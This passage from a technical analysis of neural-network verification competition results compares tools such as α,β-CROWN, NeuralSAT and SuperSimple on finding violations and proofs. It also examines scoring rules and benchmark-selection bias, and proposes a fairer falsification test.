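| CIFAR-100 (colour images) | 33 / 0 | 33 / 127 | 33 / 104 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 / 28 | 24 / 96 | 24 / 84 |
| safeNLP | 662 / 161 | 662 / 418 | 573 / 390 |
| SAT ReLU | 34 / 31 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 / 11 | 45 / 14 | 13 / 14 |

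α,β-CROWN found 175 more violations than SuperSimple. Of these, 95 come from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved nothing at all, perhaps for technical reasons. Another 61 come from two artificial benchmarks: SoundnessBench, which hides its counterexamples from attacks, and SAT ReLU, which turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. On the other benchmarks that SuperSimple could handle, α,β-CROWN found 992 violations and SuperSimple found 973, or 98% as many. Leaving out safeNLP as well, the numbers are 330 and 311, or 94%.

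On ordinary problems, PGD alone finds nearly as many violations as the best complete verifier. But this comparison includes only violations that some tool found. Most of the tools begin with an attack or random sampling, so the comparison probably underrepresents violations that attacks tend to miss.

ReluSplitter gives the clearest evidence on neuron stability. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. The benchmark contains both original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found all 24 known violations, but the number of proofs ranged from 28 to 96. This makes sense because the rewriting doesn't change the counterexamples but gives a verifier more cases to rule out.

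On SoundnessBench, by contrast, SuperSimple found none of the planted violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. In earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found at most 10 of 206, although the 2026 benchmark uses different networks. Good tools can therefore find violations that a plain PGD attack misses, whether through a stronger attack or the search itself.

Run times help show whether NeuralSAT found a violation through an attack or through its search. It took at least 11 seconds for each of the first 46 ACAS Xu problems, all of which it certified. This suggests that it spends about ten seconds on attacks and preparation before the search starts. Of the next six problems with a violation, it solved three in under 0.6 seconds, solved two after about 17 seconds, and missed one. The fast answers almost certainly came from an attack, and the slow ones probably came from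 the search. α,β-CROWN needed less than half a second for each of the six.

The ACAS Xu results also settle the discrepancy in the number of violations that Das and Mohalik reported. Three tools each certified 139 of the 186 instances and falsified the other 47, so the reported total of 51 cannot be right.

### Certified often means uncontradicted

Because the competition doesn't check proofs, the certified column can contain mistakes that no counterexample has exposed.

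The most suspicious result is on a benchmark of 200 robustness problems for small vision transformers. ACT, which came tenth overall, certified all 200, while α,β-CROWN certified 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The benchmark's designers had already removed every problem on which a strong PGD attack found a violation, so counterexamples that would expose a false proof are unlikely to be found. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal soundness problems.

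ACT's answers may all be right, but on another benchmark, which had eight violated specifications, it falsified one and made errors on the other seven. Marabou also appeared to solve every vision transformer instance in 2023, but this turned out to be due to a fault in an external solver.

The certified count can depend heavily on the scoring rules, especially for SobolBox, which returns unsat without a proof. In 2025 the organisers scored every answer twice, checking counterexamples first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. SobolBox had 1,122 certified specifications and 55 errors with no tolerance, but 740 and 437 with the tolerance, because other tools' near-miss counterexamples now counted as valid and contradicted a third of its unsat answers. Among genuine verifiers, NeuralSAT lost 12 certified specifications, CORA 18, NNV 19 and PyRAT 2, while α,β-CROWN lost none.

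Even a specification's status can be ambiguous. On an extended-track benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN certified 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one specification counts as both certified and violated. This is possible because the 2026 rules tolerate near misses.

### What the scores reward

A proof and a counterexample each earned 10 points in 2025 and 2026, but the organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. This keeps large benchmarks from dominating the ranking and makes each answer on a small benchmark count for much more. One counterexample adds 8.3 to a tool's score on a 12-problem benchmark for control systems, but only 0.09 on safeNLP.

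Rescaling explains some odd results in the table. Bright found more violations and produced more proofs than CORA, but CORA ranks higher because it solved problems on more benchmarks. SuperSimple found more violations than NeuralSAT but received less than half its score.

The 150-point deduction for an error matters even more. NeuralSAT's errors gave it a negative total on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, and a negative total counts as zero. If it had answered unknown in the 94 cases it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 overall instead of 1,726 and placed third, ahead of PyRAT.

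The organisers also raised the penalty for errors after 2022, and they gave a bonus for speed until 2024. Without that bonus, a tool that finds a counterexample in a tenth of a second scores the same as one that finds it just before the time limit. This suits certification, where any proof within the limit is welcome, but it hides differences in speed, which are among the main differences between falsification methods.

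### The developers' earlier comparisons

The papers that introduced NeuralSAT and VeriStable came out before these competitions, and both include comparisons with other tools. The NeuralSAT paper's comparison includes MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier.

| Paper | Tool | Violated | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT (2023) | NeuralSAT | 136 | 411 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 133 | 452 |
| | MN-BaB | 116 | 367 |
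| VeriStable (2024) | VeriStable | 136 | 440 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 133 | 432 |

In the first comparison, NeuralSAT found slightly more violations than α,β-CROWN but fewer proofs. In the second, VeriStable found more of both. α,β-CROWN's proof count fell from 452 to 432 between the papers, so the conditions must have differed, and the two halves of the table shouldn't be merged.

NeuralSAT's lead of three violations is little evidence that it is better than α,β-CROWN at finding them. Suppose NeuralSAT found everything that α,β-CROWN found and three more. If the two tools were equally good and chance decided each of those three cases, all three would go to the same tool a quarter of the time. Both tools use randomised attacks, so the difference could be due to the choice of random seed.

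It is also unclear what the comparison measures. NeuralSAT runs two attacks before its DPLL(T) search, and neither paper reports how many of the 136 violations each stage found. If the attacks found most of them, as the SuperSimple results suggest they might have, the column compares attack settings more than search methods. Some tools also couldn't run on every benchmark, so a lower total can reflect missing support for a type of network. MN-BaB's 116 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 136 violations were in benchmarks it could run.

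Duong and colleagues gave 10 points for a proof and 1 for a violation, so one more proof could make up for ten missed violations. Giving 10 points for each, as the competition now does, wouldn't change the tools' order. Leaving errors aside, VeriStable leads α,β-CROWN by 83 points under the first rule and 110 under the second, and α,β-CROWN leads NeuralSAT by 407 and 380.

Since then, α,β-CROWN has finished ahead of NeuralSAT in both competitions. In 2026 it found 95 more violations than NeuralSAT, excluding safeNLP. Of these, 48 come from two benchmarks on which NeuralSAT solved nothing, and 32 from SoundnessBench. The difference across all the other benchmarks is only 15, so these results give little reason to think that either search method is much better at falsification on ordinary networks.

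The gap in proofs is much larger, at 343, and also comes partly from missing support. For example, 68 of those proofs are on a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, one of the two benchmarks that NeuralSAT could not solve at all.

### Choosing the problems can decide the result

Researchers often remove easy problems from a benchmark so that it shows differences between tools. This filtering can favour one tool, even unintentionally.

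Suppose tools A and B each solve 80 of 100 problems, and whether A solves a problem has no bearing on whether B does. On average, B solves 64 of A's 80 and 16 of the other 20. If researchers discard the problems that A solves, A solves none of the remaining 20 and B solves 16, although the two tools are equally good.

Duong and colleagues used a milder version of this filter for their hard benchmarks. They discarded problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within 20 or 200 seconds, depending on the benchmark. Those two tools could still solve some of the remaining problems in the longer time allowed, but the filter removed their quickest successes without doing the same for NeuralSAT and VeriStable. The results therefore show that the newer tools can solve problems that the older ones can't solve quickly, but not which tool is better in general. To make the filter fair, the researchers could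 have removed the problems that *any* of the compared tools, including their own, solved quickly.

Filtering a benchmark doesn't always decide which verifier wins. For a 2026 benchmark of networks trained to be robust, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 specifications and chose 60 based on its running times. α,β-CROWN had failed to finish 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds, but it still came first on the benchmark with 38 solved, ahead of Vibecheck with 33 and NeuralSAT with 20.

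Removing every specification for which PGD finds a violation leaves few violations or none, so the benchmark measures certification almost exclusively. If a benchmark instead removes every specification that CROWN can prove, an incomplete verifier may be able to prove few of the rest, and its score then depends mostly on finding violations. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses this second filter, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved none of its specifications.

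The entrants also supply many of the competition's problems and vote on which ones go into the regular track. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and the developers of NeuralSAT, CORA and nnenum proposed others. People who build verifiers know which problems are worth testing, but they are also likely to propose problems that their own tools can at least read. There is no sign in the results that this decided the winner, since α,β-CROWN also did well on the benchmarks its team did not propose.

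### Do the tools complement one another?

A tool with a low total is still useful if it solves problems that the others miss. A tool's marginal contribution measures this by counting the problems that a set of tools can no longer solve when that tool is removed. This measure can be misleading when two tools solve the same problems. On an extended-track benchmark called Smart Turn, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found all 50 violations and no other tool found any. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of zero on this benchmark, even though the remaining tools would find no violations if both were removed.

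The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this problem. It is the average contribution a tool makes when the tools are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If the value of a set of tools is the number of problems they solve, each solved problem is worth one point, split equally among the tools that solved it. On Smart Turn, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck get 25 points each. On the ACAS Xu violation that NeuralSAT missed, seven tools found a counterexample, so each gets a seventh of a point.

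According to the published totals, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems in 2026, so adding other tools could raise its total by at most about 7%. Of the 209 problems it did not solve, 77 involve vision transformers, and ACT is the only tool reported to have solved all of those. Without the vision-transformer problems, the possible gain is about 4%.

For falsification, the known gain is tiny. On all but one of the regular benchmarks, no tool found more violations than α,β-CROWN. The exception is a benchmark with a single network trained on small colour images (TinyImageNet). Vibecheck found 39 violations there and α,β-CROWN found 38, so Vibecheck found at least one that α,β-CROWN missed. There may be more such cases that the totals don't reveal, because two tools with the same total may have solved different problems.

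But α,β-CROWN also found violations that the other tools missed. On a set of traffic-sign networks with sign functions, it found 36 violations, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. No other tool solved any problem in this set. Even if Vibecheck and PyRAT found different violations, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to find at least 13 of the 36.

A second tool may be more useful for checking answers than for solving extra problems, provided it doesn't use α,β-CROWN's library for bounds. NeuralSAT does use that library.

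### What a fair test would look like

No published comparison separates the search from the attacks that run before it, so it is still unknown whether DPLL(T) or branch and bound is better at falsification. A test could use the more than 1,100 violations with validated counterexamples from the 2026 competition, along with SAT ReLU's 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, whose answers are known in advance.

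The researchers should choose the set of problems before running any of the tools, and limit the number from each benchmark so that safeNLP doesn't dominate. They should include specifications that hold, so that a tool can't score well by reporting every specification as violated. Some of the violations should be ones that plain PGD misses, because otherwise most of the test would only confirm that attacks work.

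Each tool then needs to run in three ways:

- with its attacks only
- with its search only
- with both, as its developers intended

The first two runs show what each part can do alone, and the third shows whether the search adds anything to the attacks within the same total time. Switching off the attacks may take some care, because a branch-and-bound verifier also tests candidate inputs during its search. Those tests should stay on because they are part of the search, but any gradient-based attack that starts from a candidate should be off. To compare the searches themselves, the researchers could also give every tool the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, as Zhang, Bandara and colleagues did when they tested Oliva against its baseline.

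All the tools should have the same time and hardware. The competition matches machines by price, so an entrant can choose 64 processor threads without a graphics processor or 32 with one. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to rent. Running every tool on both machines, where possible, would compare the algorithms better, because a method that processes thousands of cases at once may lose its advantage without a graphics processor. The researchers should also record when each counterexample appears and report how many each tool finds within, say, 1, 10 and 100 seconds.

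Repeated runs matter for falsification because a tool can find a violation in one run and miss it in another. Suppose two copies of the same tool each have a 30% chance of finding a particular violation within the time limit. If each copy runs once on 100 such violations, exactly one copy will succeed on about 42 of them, and the two totals could easily differ by several. Averaging over ten seeds removes much of this noise.

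Comparing the tools violation by violation also helps. If two tools differ on only a few violations, chance is a plausible explanation. Even when every difference favours the same tool, there must be at least six differences before the probability of such a result by chance falls below 5%.

The same strict checking rules should apply to every tool, for both counterexamples and unsat answers. A counterexample should meet the input condition exactly and violate the specification with no tolerance, and borderline cases should be listed separately. An unsat answer on a problem with a known violation should count as an error. On the other problems, the researchers should ask for a proof certificate from any tool that can produce one.

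Such a test is feasible. With 500 violations, three configurations, ten seeds and a limit of 100 seconds per run, testing one tool would take at most 417 hours of machine time, about three times the maximum for the regular track in 2026. The actual time would be much lower wherever the attacks succeed in the first second.
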